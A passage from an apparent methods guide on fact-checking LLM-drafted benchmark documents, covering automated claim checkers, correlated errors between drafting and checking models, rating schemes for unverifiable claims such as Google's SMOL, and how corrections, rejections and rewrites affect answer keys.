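EAVer, the best of these, still labeled more than a third of unsupported claims as supported. The rates cover only claims that the checker extracted in a form close enough to the human version, so they don't count errors lost when the text was split into claims. A "supported" label from any of these programs is a poor reason to skip human review of a claim.

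Newer models might do better in the same checking routines. Zheng and colleagues ran the older multi-step checkers on GPT-4.1, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.8 is also no longer Anthropic's best model, and it could not search in this test.

On the VeriFastScore test set, EAVer was most accurate on claims it had rated high-confidence (85.1%), but it was less accurate on medium-confidence claims (67.3%) than on low-confidence ones (80.4%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims are deceptively familiar. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation a year later. Low-confidence claims often contain rare names, which make the search more precise.

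Some detectors mark doubtful words in the text itself instead of splitting it into claims, which suits post-editing because the reviewer sees where the problem is. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven detectors on six kinds of LLM output, including biographies, summaries and translations. GPT-5 mini with reasoning on was the best overall at identifying faulty sentences. It had an F1 score of 0.69, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. It marked at least part of 74.9% of the passages that human annotators had marked.

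Detectors trained for one kind of text did badly on others. One scored 0.87 on question answering from the dataset that supplied its training material, but 0.51 on translations. A benchmark builder should therefore test such a detector on a few dozen case files that people have already checked before using it on other invented files. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) points out that existing checkers mostly suit simple factual claims, so long analytical documents may be harder still.

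### Sending flagged claims to a person

After checking each claim, the software must select which ones a person should review. *Auto-Benchmark Card* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that selects them by score. The system checks descriptions of a benchmark's purpose, methods and limitations, not the source documents in the benchmark, so the paper illustrates the mechanism but provides no evidence about errors in drafted articles.

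An LLM drafts the benchmark's description from its research paper and its pages on software platforms. The system splits the draft into statements, retrieves relevant passages from the same sources, and gives each statement a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the sources support the statement, a score around 0.5 means it is neutral or unverifiable, and a score near 0 means the sources contradict it. The system flags low-scoring statements, and either an LLM rewrites the affected field using only the relevant evidence or a person corrects it.

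The scores come from *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025), a program that starts every claim at a probability of 0.5 and adjusts that probability based on the evidence. In the paper's example, source A supports a claim with a probability of 0.8, and source B contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. If both sources are reliable, the weight for the claim is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the weight against it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim's probability is then 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. FactReasoner assumes each source has a 1% chance of being wrong, which raises the result to 0.32.

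Now the search finds source C, which contradicts source B but contains nothing about the claim. The software gives source B less weight, and the score rises to 0.59. The verdict changes from "probably false" to "probably true", so a reviewer should see the sources as well as the score.

A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the search found nothing or that equally strong sources support and contradict the claim. Hofmann and colleagues don't give a cut-off for a "low" score, but a builder would have to choose one above 0.5 to catch claims like the one about Baker's desk. The automatic rewrite also needs another check, because models often added unsupported details when Jha and colleagues asked them to polish a paragraph.

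Hofmann and colleagues also point out that checking each claim separately can't show that the most important one is missing. For example, if a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish, with a few questions about Portuguese, a description that lists only Portuguese as its language would pass, because the sources do mention Portuguese.

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies documents closer to a benchmark's source documents. Four AI systems, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 1,440 memos about 30 companies. Each system could use only a fixed set of official documents, such as company filings and earnings releases. Software then extracted 77,272 claims from the memos and checked them against those official documents.

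In an audit of the splitting, 96% of 500 extracted claims had the correct boundaries, 100% kept the intended meaning, and 91% had the correct type. The type determines how the software looks for evidence. For example, it checks a growth rate by recalculating it, and a statement about strategy by searching the text.

People also reviewed 200 claims that the software had labelled as refuted, and agreed with the label for 188 of them (94%). Most of the disagreements concerned reporting periods, definitions of financial measures, or evidence that was relevant but didn't directly contradict the claim. The researchers also saw the software compare a quarterly figure with evidence for the full year. The 94% figure shows that a "refuted" label is usually right, but it doesn't measure how many false claims the software labelled as verified.

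The software refuted between 1.2% and 1.8% of each system's claims, yet 37% to 41% of each system's memos contained at least one refuted claim. If a memo has *n* claims and each has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For DeepSeek's memos, with about 48 claims each and a refutation rate of 1.17%, this gives 43%, close to the observed 40%. For the GPT-5.5 system it gives 68%, but the observed rate was only 37% because the errors clustered in fewer memos, at about three per affected memo. A builder with similar drafts can expect to correct more than a third of them.

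A reviewer would need to see the unverified claims as well as the refuted ones. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found claims about events after the reporting period, which the software risks labelling as unverified rather than refuted because nothing in the documents directly contradicts them. Based on the published counts, the reviewer would check about four to six claims per memo, out of roughly 50 to 60. Adding the claims labelled partially verified would bring the total to between 21 and 27, so the amount of work the software saves depends mostly on whether the reviewer also checks those.

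### When the checker resembles the drafter

A model that has wrongly learned that the Forth Bridge took six years to build may write the error and then approve it, and a related model may do the same. Measurements support this objection, although few involve long documents.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. A benchmark builder who uses the strongest available model to check a strong drafter may therefore get a checker that shares more of the drafter's errors.

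*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models tend to approve their own wrong answers, using questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers, with no label showing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors generally were, the paper reports that models were more likely to accept their own errors, possibly because of shared blind spots or a familiar style of answer.

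A checker from another model family should reduce this problem but won't remove it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different companies made correlated errors, even when each company's more capable model was used. Those judges were grading work against written criteria, not checking facts, and some of their shared errors may have come from unclear criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

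Shared errors can also distort the evaluation of a checker. In Huang and Lane's test, GPT-5 mini completely missed 2,524 of the passages that human annotators had marked. GPT-5.4 then sorted these misses by cause and attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes. If that is right, GPT-5 mini found about 89% of the real errors instead of 75%. But both models come from OpenAI, and no expert checked the sorting, so the 89% could partly reflect errors that the two models share.

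Giving the checking model outside evidence seems to help more than switching to a different model family. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether claims from biographies it had written were true. Without sources, it approved 90.1% of them, whereas human annotators had found support for 58.3%. With passages from Wikipedia, it approved 65.1%. These are 2023 models, but the comparison isolates the effect of the evidence because nothing else changed.

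Without sources, ChatGPT overestimated the accuracy of its own biographies by 32 points and of those by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, by about 40 points, so the overestimate of its own work is not simply a case of a model favouring itself. A checker based on Meta's LLaMA, also without sources, gave ChatGPT's biographies 50.5%, which is much closer to the human figure but almost the same as the 50% that random guessing would have given.

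Evidence helps only if it is independent of the draft. If the drafting model also wrote the plan for a real-world text, a checker that uses that plan as evidence will accept every error the draft repeats from it.

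## Rating claims as true, false or unverifiable

Reviewers can consult any source to check the doubtful claims that software passes on to them, but they will run out of time before settling some. They therefore need a rule for when to stop searching and a label for the claims they couldn't settle. Caswell and colleagues at Google had to choose both for SMOL, their translation dataset.

### How Google rated the SMOL documents

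Google released SMOL as training data with factuality labels. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) also lists it as a training dataset. But its LLM-drafted documents are much like those a translation benchmark would use, and people checked the facts in all of them.

The researchers wanted simple English documents on many subjects for professionals to translate into languages with little text online. They used templates to produce a few thousand prompts that varied in topic, tense, formality and other features, and a language model wrote the drafts. The researchers reviewed more than 1,000 drafts by hand, mainly to remove dull or questionable ones. Software then ranked the candidates by how much new wording each added to the collection. Translators received the top-ranked documents, between 66 and 584 depending on the language.

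The ratings don't measure how often the model made mistakes, because someone had already removed questionable drafts. The raw error rate was probably higher. The researchers labelled the remaining errors instead of correcting them. Correcting an English sentence after translation means correcting it in as many as 100 languages, whereas one label can cover them all.

Three raters judged every document, choosing from five ratings and explaining each choice with cited sources. "Clear Issue(s)" and "Minor Issue(s)" are for errors, and "Not Sure" means that the rater couldn't decide. Together, the other two ratings cover accurate documents and those with nothing to check, such as stories.

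Under the instructions, raters choose "Not Sure" if a claim would take more than ten minutes to verify. That limit is generous for one claim, but a document with a dozen obscure claims could still take each rater two hours.

The instructions also allow outdated facts. This does no harm in translation, but in a knowledge test, a document that names a former prime minister as the current one will produce a wrong answer key. Adding the year to the sentence usually solves the problem. *AutoData* (2026), a method for selecting training text, has a narrower exemption. It prompts a Gemini model to list factual errors but leave out statements that used to be true, unless they are clearly wrong today.

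Caswell and colleagues publish the ratings of one document that cites research by the Geena Davis Institute, which studies how films portray women:

| Rater | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor Issue(s) | The document has 30% of female characters in speaking roles, but the institute found 36.3% |
| 2 | Minor Issue(s) | The institute's studies don't explicitly support the claim that 12% of female characters work outside the home |
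| 3 | Not Sure | The claims are generally true, but the rater couldn't confirm the 12% |

Raters 1 and 2 chose the same rating for unrelated reasons, while raters 2 and 3 chose different ratings although both had found a percentage they couldn't trace. Rater 3 cited the report that rater 1 had used for the 36.3%, but didn't mention the discrepancy.

The correction looks doubtful, because it would mean that nearly two-thirds of female characters never speak. The 36.3% may be women's share of all speaking roles. An editor fixing the document would do better to check the report than to copy the rater's number.

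### How much the raters agreed

Caswell and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which was between 0.82 and 0.87 for each pair of raters. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is the share of documents to which both raters gave the same rating. The expected agreement, *p*ₑ, is the share on which they would match if each rater's ratings were assigned to the documents at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

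Suppose two raters judge 100 documents, 60 of which are stories, using three ratings:

| | B: nothing to check | B: accurate | B: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: nothing to check** | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **A: accurate** | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| **A: error** | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 documents, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each rater used the three ratings for 60, 25 and 15 documents, so *p*ₑ is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445. Kappa is therefore 0.455 ÷ 0.555, or 0.82, the same as the lowest figure for SMOL.

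Most of this agreement comes from the stories, which are easy to recognise. On the 40 documents that make factual claims, kappa is 0.47. At least one rater saw an error in 20 of them, but both did in only 10. SMOL also contains stories and dialogues, so its high kappa may partly have the same cause. Two raters can also agree on a rating without having found the same error, as the ratings of the film document show.

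The paper uses only a chart to show how often raters chose each rating, but Caswell and colleagues have released every rater's judgements in a separate file, so anyone can count the ratings and recalculate kappa without the stories. The count may not match the chart exactly, because the dataset card now lists 661 rated documents and the paper describes 584.

### Turning three ratings into one label

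Most users will see only one label for each document. The label is "has_errors" if any of the three raters chose "Minor Issue(s)" or "Clear Issue(s)", and "ok" otherwise. The film document is therefore labelled "has_errors".

Now suppose that a drafted article about a small town in Malawi includes this sentence:

> Grace Phiri opened the town's first bakery in 1962.

All three raters search for ten minutes, find nothing, and choose "Not Sure". Nobody has reported an error, so the label is "ok". The film document would have had the same label if its first two raters had also chosen "Not Sure".

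The dataset card includes a real example of an "ok" document, a dialogue in which two drivers quarrel and one claims to be Ernest Hemingway. According to a comment on the card, a story has no factual claim that could be wrong. This dialogue gets the same label as an article that three people confirmed and the bakery article, which nobody could confirm. A builder who keeps only the "ok" documents for a knowledge test may therefore keep invented facts.

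*HalluVerse25* (2025) merges categories in a similar way. Annotators compare an edited sentence with the original and look for factual errors. They label the pair 0 if the edited sentence is accurate, if the original contains nothing to check, or if the edited sentence is ungrammatical.

Users of SMOL can repair the label because the individual ratings are public. They can keep "has_errors", relabel the remaining documents with at least one "Not Sure" rating as "unverifiable", and leave the rest as "ok". Separating stories from confirmed articles would still need a fourth label.

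A single rating for a whole document can also hide an unverifiable claim when the document contains an error. If the bakery article also gave the wrong capital of Malawi, the raters would report the capital. The unverifiable claim about the bakery would remain after an editor corrected the capital, so the document needs a new rating rather than just a new label.

The number of raters who must report an error matters too. Suppose three raters work independently, and each notices 70% of flawed documents and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones:

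| Label a document "has_errors" if | Flawed documents labelled | Sound documents labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Any rater reports an error | 97.3% | 14.3% |
| At least two do | 78.4% | 0.7% |
| All three do | 34.3% | 0.01% |

SMOL uses the rule in the top row. This suits someone who has plenty of documents and wants a clean subset, because losing some sound ones does little harm. The benefit is probably smaller than in the table, because raters who use the same search engine tend to miss the same errors.

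A single "Minor Issue(s)" rating determines SMOL's label even when two other raters found nothing wrong, but three "Not Sure" ratings have no effect on it.

### When to stop searching

A time limit is easy to apply, but the rating then depends on who does the search. A rater who reads Chichewa, one of Malawi's main languages, might confirm the bakery in five minutes, while one who searches only in English would give up after ten.

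Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) limited how far annotators searched for evidence in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*. To test MIND, a method for detecting hallucinations from a model's internal activity, they had six open models continue Wikipedia articles. Annotators checked each generated sentence on Wikipedia and then, if necessary, with Google. They rated a sentence "Unverifiable" if neither Wikipedia nor the top 20 search results confirmed it. They could not use chatbots.

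A limit of twenty search results is easier for another team to repeat than a limit of ten minutes of searching, but they can't repeat it exactly because search results change and depend on the wording of the query. If the first twenty results were about other people called Grace Phiri, the claim about the bakery would be rated unverifiable, even if the 21st result was a local history that mentioned it.

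Two annotators judged every sentence and passage, and the researchers kept only the data on which both annotators agreed. The released labels have two values, hallucination and no hallucination, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the sentences marked "Unverifiable". Its table lists 1,494 of 3,582 sentences (42%) as hallucinations. These may include unverifiable sentences, so 42% may not be the rate of false statements.

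Keeping only the sentences on which annotators agree also changes the mix of true and false ones. If two independent annotators each notice 70% of false sentences and wrongly flag 5% of true ones, they will disagree on 42% of the false sentences and 9.5% of the true ones. Discarding those sentences would remove false ones at more than four times the rate of true ones and make the models look more accurate than they were.

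*MUCH* (2025), a set of LLM-written claims in several languages, uses the same rule, with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as the annotators. It first included a neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant evidence, which the models rarely used but which caused most of their disagreements. Its builders dropped the label, had the models label everything again as correct or incorrect, and removed the samples on which the models disagreed. This removes unclear claims only if the models disagree on them, and two models from the same company may make the same guess.

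Unclear cases are worth removing from a fact-checking test because they can distort the results. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) evaluated 13 models on examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that about 16% of the data was ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the ranking of the models substantially. Removing unclear cases is easy when the claims are separate, but sentences in an article can depend on each other. If a benchmark builder cuts the bakery's opening from an article, a later sentence about Phiri's second shop may stop making sense.

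Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH*, searched again for evidence on doubtful cases instead of discarding them. They collected about 4,400 LLM answers to questions in English and Chinese, along with reference documents such as encyclopedia articles. For each sentence in an answer, software found a relevant passage, about 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) long in English. GPT-4 then labelled the sentence as supported, contradicted, unverifiable or containing no fact. If a sentence was unverifiable because the software had missed the right passage, GPT-4 tried again with a passage six times as long. People settled the remaining cases and checked GPT-4's other labels.

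The second search is an improvement that adds little work, because it applies only to sentences that failed the first one. Ji and colleagues estimate that human annotation usually takes about 20 minutes per answer. Answers average fewer than three sentences, so each sentence takes about seven minutes, not far below SMOL's limit for a claim. Without GPT-4, one annotator would need almost 1,500 hours to cover all the answers.

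In *ANAH*, "unverifiable" means only that the reference documents don't support the sentence. One answer credited Omar Khayyam with contributing to the decimal system. The annotation marks this claim as unverifiable and suggests deleting it, but a history of mathematics might confirm or refute it. Other teams can repeat such a judgement because the evidence is fixed, but the judgement reveals less about whether the claim is true.

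Unverifiable sentences were more common than contradicted ones in every group of answers:

| Answers | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with reference documents, English | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with reference documents, Chinese | 8.0% | 16.1% |
| InternLM-7B without them, English | 24.1% | 32.9% |
| InternLM-7B without them, Chinese | 28.1% | 35.9% |

The table covers answers, not source documents, and both models are several generations old. It also can't show how much the reference documents helped, because the answers written without them came from a different, weaker model.

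GPT-4's labels matched the human ones least often for unverifiable sentences (75.7%), compared with 83.7% for contradicted sentences and 90.2% for supported ones. One passage can show that a claim is contradicted, but labelling a claim unverifiable means judging that no passage would settle it, and people and models end their search at different points.

### Deleting, keeping or labelling what nobody could verify

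Deleting every unverifiable claim makes a document safer but removes true statements along with invented ones. In LLMpedia's *Factuality Evaluation*, software checked 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that GPT-5 mini wrote. It compared each claim with Wikipedia, other web sources or both, and returned 17,224 "supported" verdicts, 254 "refuted" and 15,390 "unverifiable". Verdicts outnumber claims because some claims went through both checks. A claim missing from Wikipedia may still have support elsewhere on the web.

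The totals still give a minimum for the number of claims that were neither supported nor refuted. Even if every "supported" verdict belonged to a different claim, 2,868 claims would have no support. At most 254 of those were refuted, so at least 2,614, or 13%, were neither. Deleting them would remove at least ten claims for every one that the software refuted.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the unverifiable claims are false and how much damage a false one would do. Let *p* be the chance that an unverifiable claim is false, *F* the cost of keeping a false claim, and *T* the cost of losing a true one. Deletion is the better choice if *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*T*, which means that

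*p* > *T* ÷ (*F* + *T*)

If keeping a false claim does four times as much damage as deleting a true one, the builder should delete unverifiable claims when more than one in five of them is false. A false claim does almost no damage in a translation test, so unverifiable claims can stay, but it does a lot of damage in a knowledge test if it might end up in the answer key.

The builder doesn't know *p*, but can estimate it by giving a specialist much more time to settle a small random sample of the unverifiable claims. Errors elsewhere in the document may also help the builder judge a claim. In *ANAH*'s English answers, a sentence had a 58.5% chance of being contradicted or unverifiable if an earlier one was, and a 14.6% chance if not. Ji and colleagues interpret this as errors building on one another. But their data combines answers from a fairly accurate model and a much weaker one, so an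 early error is also a sign that the weaker model probably wrote the answer. Under either explanation, there is more reason to doubt the claim about the bakery if the same article gets the capital wrong.

Deleting unverifiable claims mainly risks losing facts that are obscure but true. Phiri's bakery may be real and well known in the town without appearing on any website. Caswell and colleagues want future datasets to cover subjects that matter to speakers of the datasets' languages, and a rule that deletes whatever an English-language search can't confirm would remove many of those subjects. It would also make a reading test easier to answer from memory, because the remaining facts are the most likely to be in a model's training data.

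Keeping the claims without a label preserves these facts, but nobody can later tell them from confirmed ones. *AutoData* takes this approach, with a prompt that instructs the model to list only errors it is confident about, on the grounds that false alarms are worse than missed errors. An article full of plausible inventions could therefore produce an empty list, just like an accurate one. This may be reasonable when choosing among huge numbers of web pages for training, but a benchmark builder has far fewer documents and can record which claims are in doubt.

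A separate label takes more work, and annotators may disagree about it, as they did in *MUCH*. The label also has to stay accurate when the text changes. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset, had three annotators label English health claims using three classes, then carried the labels over to translations into African languages. SMOL's labels also cover its translations. If a translator corrects a date without reporting it, the translated document is accurate but still has the label "has_errors".

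The label "unverifiable" is most useful when it applies to a single claim and comes with a note of where and when the reviewer searched. If an article mentions a bakery that the reviewer couldn't verify, the builder of a reading test can keep it and even ask when it opened, because the article gives the answer. In a knowledge test, the sentence can stay in the article as long as no question depends on it.

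## Editing, replacing and rejecting drafts

Once reviewers have labelled the claims in a drafted document, an editor can correct the false ones. This keeps the document's subject in the benchmark but may leave a later sentence that no longer fits the corrected text. The benchmark's builder can instead reject the whole draft, which avoids half-corrected text but tends to remove subjects that are hard to verify. A third option is to have a model write a replacement, which may contain new errors and needs a complete check.

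### Correcting the text

In *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced editors revised 2,187 responses written by ten open models from 2023 and early 2024. The models had been given requests such as summarising a text or answering a question. The editors checked facts where necessary, corrected errors, improved the style and proofread the result, and a lead editor then checked every submission. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of a response, but the editors changed about 70% on average. Several said that rewriting a whole section often worked better than repairing parts of it.

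Much of that editing did not correct factual errors. One model listed the colours in the electronic game Simon as red, blue, orange and green. Orange should be yellow, so changing one of the answer's 14 words would have fixed it. The editor wrote 33 words instead, including a new sentence about how to play. The new sentence is accurate, but it adds claims that someone has to check.

In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), annotators judge each edit to an LLM-drafted hospital summary separately. An edit may add only details that a clinician's own summary supports and remove only details that are inconsistent with it, and the edited text must fit the rest of the draft. A benchmark builder could apply the same test with the plan or the sources in place of the clinician's summary.

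Experts' corrections also need to be reviewed by someone else. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 health conversations from an international benchmark, and the criteria for scoring a model's reply, for use in Japan. The conversations are source documents because the tested model reads them before replying. GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese versions. For each part, a specialist physician accepted the draft, went back to a plain machine translation, or wrote a new version. Two other physicians then reviewed everything without knowing where each part came from.

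The specialists accepted the draft for 175 of the 191 conversation turns and rewrote 13. The reviewers later found problems in 4 of the 79 conversations. Among the scoring criteria, the reviewers flagged 5.0% of the accepted drafts, 14.1% of the plain translations and 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites, or about three of 45. That is too few to compare rewriting with accepting a draft, but it shows that a physician's rewrite can need correcting.

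### Rejecting the draft

In *FinDocMRE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) had reviewers discard flawed items instead of repairing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted questions, answers and explanations about charts in 2,878 real financial reports. Three financial researchers checked each item, and any one of them could reject it. About 55% of the items passed, leaving 12,207, which implies that the researchers discarded roughly 10,000.

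Rejecting an item can't introduce a new contradiction, because nobody changes the text. But it also removes sound material. The guidelines treat poor grammar or an implausible wrong option in a multiple-choice question as seriously as a false answer. If each of the three reviewers independently rejected 18% of the drafts for any reason, 55% (0.82³) would survive.

Rejecting drafts also changes what a benchmark covers. Suppose a builder drafts 50 articles about well-documented towns and 50 about obscure ones, all accurate. If reviewers can confirm 80% of the articles about well-documented towns but only 30% of those about obscure towns, rejecting the rest leaves 40 and 15. The share about obscure towns falls from 50% to 27%.

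In some benchmarks this skew is deliberate. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) presents a test that uses geometry diagrams and discards every problem that its annotators failed to solve, so models face only problems that people can solve. The pass rate was 56.0%, almost the same as in FinDocMRE, but nearly all rejections were due to invalid or badly drawn diagrams.

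Filtering doesn't always leave an easier set. *PADMÉ* (2026) used LLM judges to filter 150 pairs that human annotators had compared. The annotators agreed more on the remaining pairs, but their average confidence rose only from 1.49 to 1.51 out of 2. This is weak evidence about factual articles, because a comparison is usually hard when the two options are close, whereas an obscure fact is hard because the evidence is difficult to find. A builder can measure the skew directly by counting the drafts written and kept for each subject, then order more where too few remain.

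For *XL-DocBench* (2026), a model drafted 3,550 questions about real reports, regulations and manuals. A team of 194 experts answered the questions themselves, marked the supporting pages, made repairs where the evidence was clear, and removed the rest. They kept 2,104 questions (59.3%). Even these drafts had not always been right in every detail. For the questions in the final set, the software had proposed an average of 9.1 pages of evidence, while the experts marked 2.3.

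The builders then removed another 585 questions for being too easy, leaving 1,519. Overall retention was 43%, but this is a poor measure of accuracy because all 585 had passed the expert check.

Removing easy items can raise the share of faulty ones. *CoverBench* (2024), a test of claim checking, warns that selecting items that models get wrong also selects more wrongly labelled items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted items have a wrong answer key. A model answers 60% of the 950 sound items correctly and is marked wrong on 45 of the 50 faulty ones. Keeping only the items on which the model was marked wrong leaves 380 sound items and 45 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 10.6%.

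CoverBench's builders reduced this risk by selecting claims that models misjudged without seeing the document, because a wrong answer given without the document is not evidence that the label is wrong. XL-DocBench's builders removed questions they thought required too little searching or reasoning, so the effect may be smaller there. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) finished all filtering before freezing a file of 1,000 test items and made no later cuts based on model performance.

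### Writing a replacement

A replacement draft is as likely to be defective as a first draft, unless the builder changes the instructions or the model. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are defective, and reviewers find and reject 16 of them. If a model writes 16 replacements at the same error rate and nobody checks them, about three will be defective. Together with the four that reviewers missed, that leaves about seven defective documents in the set. If reviewers check the replacements just as carefully and reject defective ones until the set is full, about five will remain.

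People can write the replacements instead, but this uses up much of the time that drafting was meant to save. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiBench*, used GPT-5.2 to draft research tasks, each a chain of questions about real scientific papers. Five annotators with doctorates in computer science then revised them. Of the 102 released tasks, they kept 8% as drafted, lightly edited 6%, rewrote the final question in 27% and rewrote all the questions in 33%. They completely rebuilt the remaining 26%, including the choice of papers.

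A model asked to revise the old draft can damage parts that were already correct. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents and asked for a complex change, such as splitting an accounting ledger into several files by type of expense. They then asked for the reverse change, which should have restored the original. After one round trip, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% for similarity to the original, and GPT-5.4 scored 94.3%. After ten round trips, the three strongest models had lost about 25% of the content on average.

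Newer models have since replaced these, and splitting a ledger is much harder than correcting a date. But the models introduced a few severe errors scattered through the document, which a person rereading it could easily miss. A comparison of the two versions therefore has to include the paragraphs the model had no reason to change.

### What edit and retention rates leave out

*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the faults in the drafts for its disaster-management benchmark. An LLM used existing passages to draft 2,000 multiple-choice questions with their options, and 1,000 open-ended questions with some of their answers. The shares below are approximate and come from the reviewers' logs.

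| Problem in the draft | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible or trivial wrong options | 35% | – |
| Factual inaccuracy in the question | 20% | – |
| Ambiguous wording | 15% | 20% |
| Incomplete answer | – | 25% |
| Overly general answer | – | 15% |
| Other minor problems | 5% | 15% |

Elsewhere the paper puts weak wrong options at about 25%, so the table is only a rough guide. The most common problem in the multiple-choice drafts made questions too easy rather than factually wrong. An edit rate that counts every change therefore can't show how often the model got a fact wrong.

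The experts rewrote 35% of the multiple-choice questions, 45% of the wrong options, 30% of the open-ended questions and 80% to 100% of the open-ended answers, but the published item count was 3,000 both before and after review. FinDocMRE's written protocol allows no edits, and only about 55% of its drafts were kept. Rewrite and retention rates therefore depend as much on what the reviewers were allowed to do as on the quality of the drafts.

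The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how serious the error was. Dong and colleagues count correcting a wrong answer as a light edit. They also checked that each final question depended on the earlier ones, so a completely rewritten question may have been accurate but badly designed.

Even heavy editing can miss an error in the source passage. In one of Chen and colleagues' published examples, an expert replaced a vague answer about electronic waste in Indian cities with figures from the passage. The new answer gives 42% for large household appliances, 34% for communications equipment and 14% for consumer electronics. The passage describes the 14% as "the remaining" share, but the three figures add up to 90%. The edited answer matches the passage, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

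Three invented teams show how little a retention rate reveals about the errors left behind. Each starts with 100 drafts and keeps 55:

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts at the start | 45 | 60 | 10 |
| Defective drafts rejected | 43 | 45 | 5 |
| Sound drafts rejected | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Defective drafts among the 55 kept | 2 (4%) | 15 (27%) | 5 (9%) |

Team B's reviewers rejected a larger number of defective drafts than any other team's, but its released set is the worst, so rejection counts are not a reliable measure of the released set's quality. Edit rates, including those for LoCoMo's conversations, have the same weakness.

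Estimating the residual error rate requires checking a sample of the finished items. Chen and colleagues did something close to this by having experts answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the experts' answers matched the key on 954. The 46 mismatches could be faulty keys or mistakes by the experts, and an expert can also agree with a wrong key. The result is still better evidence about the finished questions than the rewrite rates are.

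### How one corrected date spreads

Suppose a model drafts this paragraph for a reading test:

> The Suez Canal opened in 1859 and joined the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. Ships could then sail from Europe to Asia without going around Africa. The Panama Canal opened 55 years later, in 1914.

The builder writes four questions about the draft. A reviewer then notices that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 (work on it began in 1859) and corrects the date in the first sentence.

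| Question | Existing key | Correct key after the change |
|---|---|---|
| When did the Suez Canal open? | 1859 | 1869 |
| How many years later did the Panama Canal open? | 55 | 45 |
| Which of the two canals opened first? | Suez | Suez |
| Which seas does the Suez Canal join? | Mediterranean and Red Sea | Mediterranean and Red Sea |

The last sentence is now wrong, because 55 years after 1869 is 1924. Two answer keys are also wrong, and searching for "1859" would find only one of them, because the other is "55". If nobody notices, a model that copies "55" from the last sentence gets a point, and a model that subtracts the dates and answers "45" doesn't. For a reading test, the original draft was better than this half-corrected version, because it was consistent with itself and with its key.

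Some dependent sentences contain no number to search for. If the draft had said that Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in the year the canal opened, correcting the canal's date would have made that sentence false too.

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether LLM editors update the sentences that depend on a changed fact. Each test changes one fact in an artificial research paper, and an average of about 16 other sentences depend on it. In one paper, a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, so a later reference to "a few hundred items" is no longer true. A simple find-and-replace program updated 75% of the dependent sentences in a mixed set, mostly those that repeated the number or a standard label for it. Among sentences that depended on the fact only indirectly, the best LLM editor updated 70.5% and the weakest 14.8%.

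Kruthof built these papers to contain many dependencies, so an ordinary article will probably have fewer. But an LLM classifier still found descriptions that depended on a number, such as "large-scale" for a dataset of a certain size, in 37.2% of 199 recent papers on language benchmarks and datasets.

A correction can affect scoring rules as well as answer keys. In one conversation about a cough syrup, Hisada and colleagues replaced the original medicine with a Japanese product that has different ingredients. One scoring rule would then have penalised models for describing the Japanese product accurately, so they rewrote the rule too.

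### Correct and freeze the text, then write the questions

The document should be finished before anyone writes questions about it, because a later change to it can make a question or its key wrong. The reviewer corrects the document and rereads all of it for sentences that depended on the old facts. The builder then freezes it by saving a numbered version that nobody may change without recording the change. People or models then write the questions and keys from the frozen text. Translation should also wait until the text is frozen.

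Style edits should also come before the freeze. For *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory, reviewers check whether the planned facts can be recovered from each conversation and whether it reads naturally. People then refine the unnatural conversations. A style edit can remove a planned fact, so the builder should check again afterward that the facts can be recovered.

If the facts come from a plan, question writers can start before the document is frozen, as long as they do the final check of each answer key against the frozen document. The plan for the canal paragraph, for example, might contain the right date while the text still has the wrong interval.

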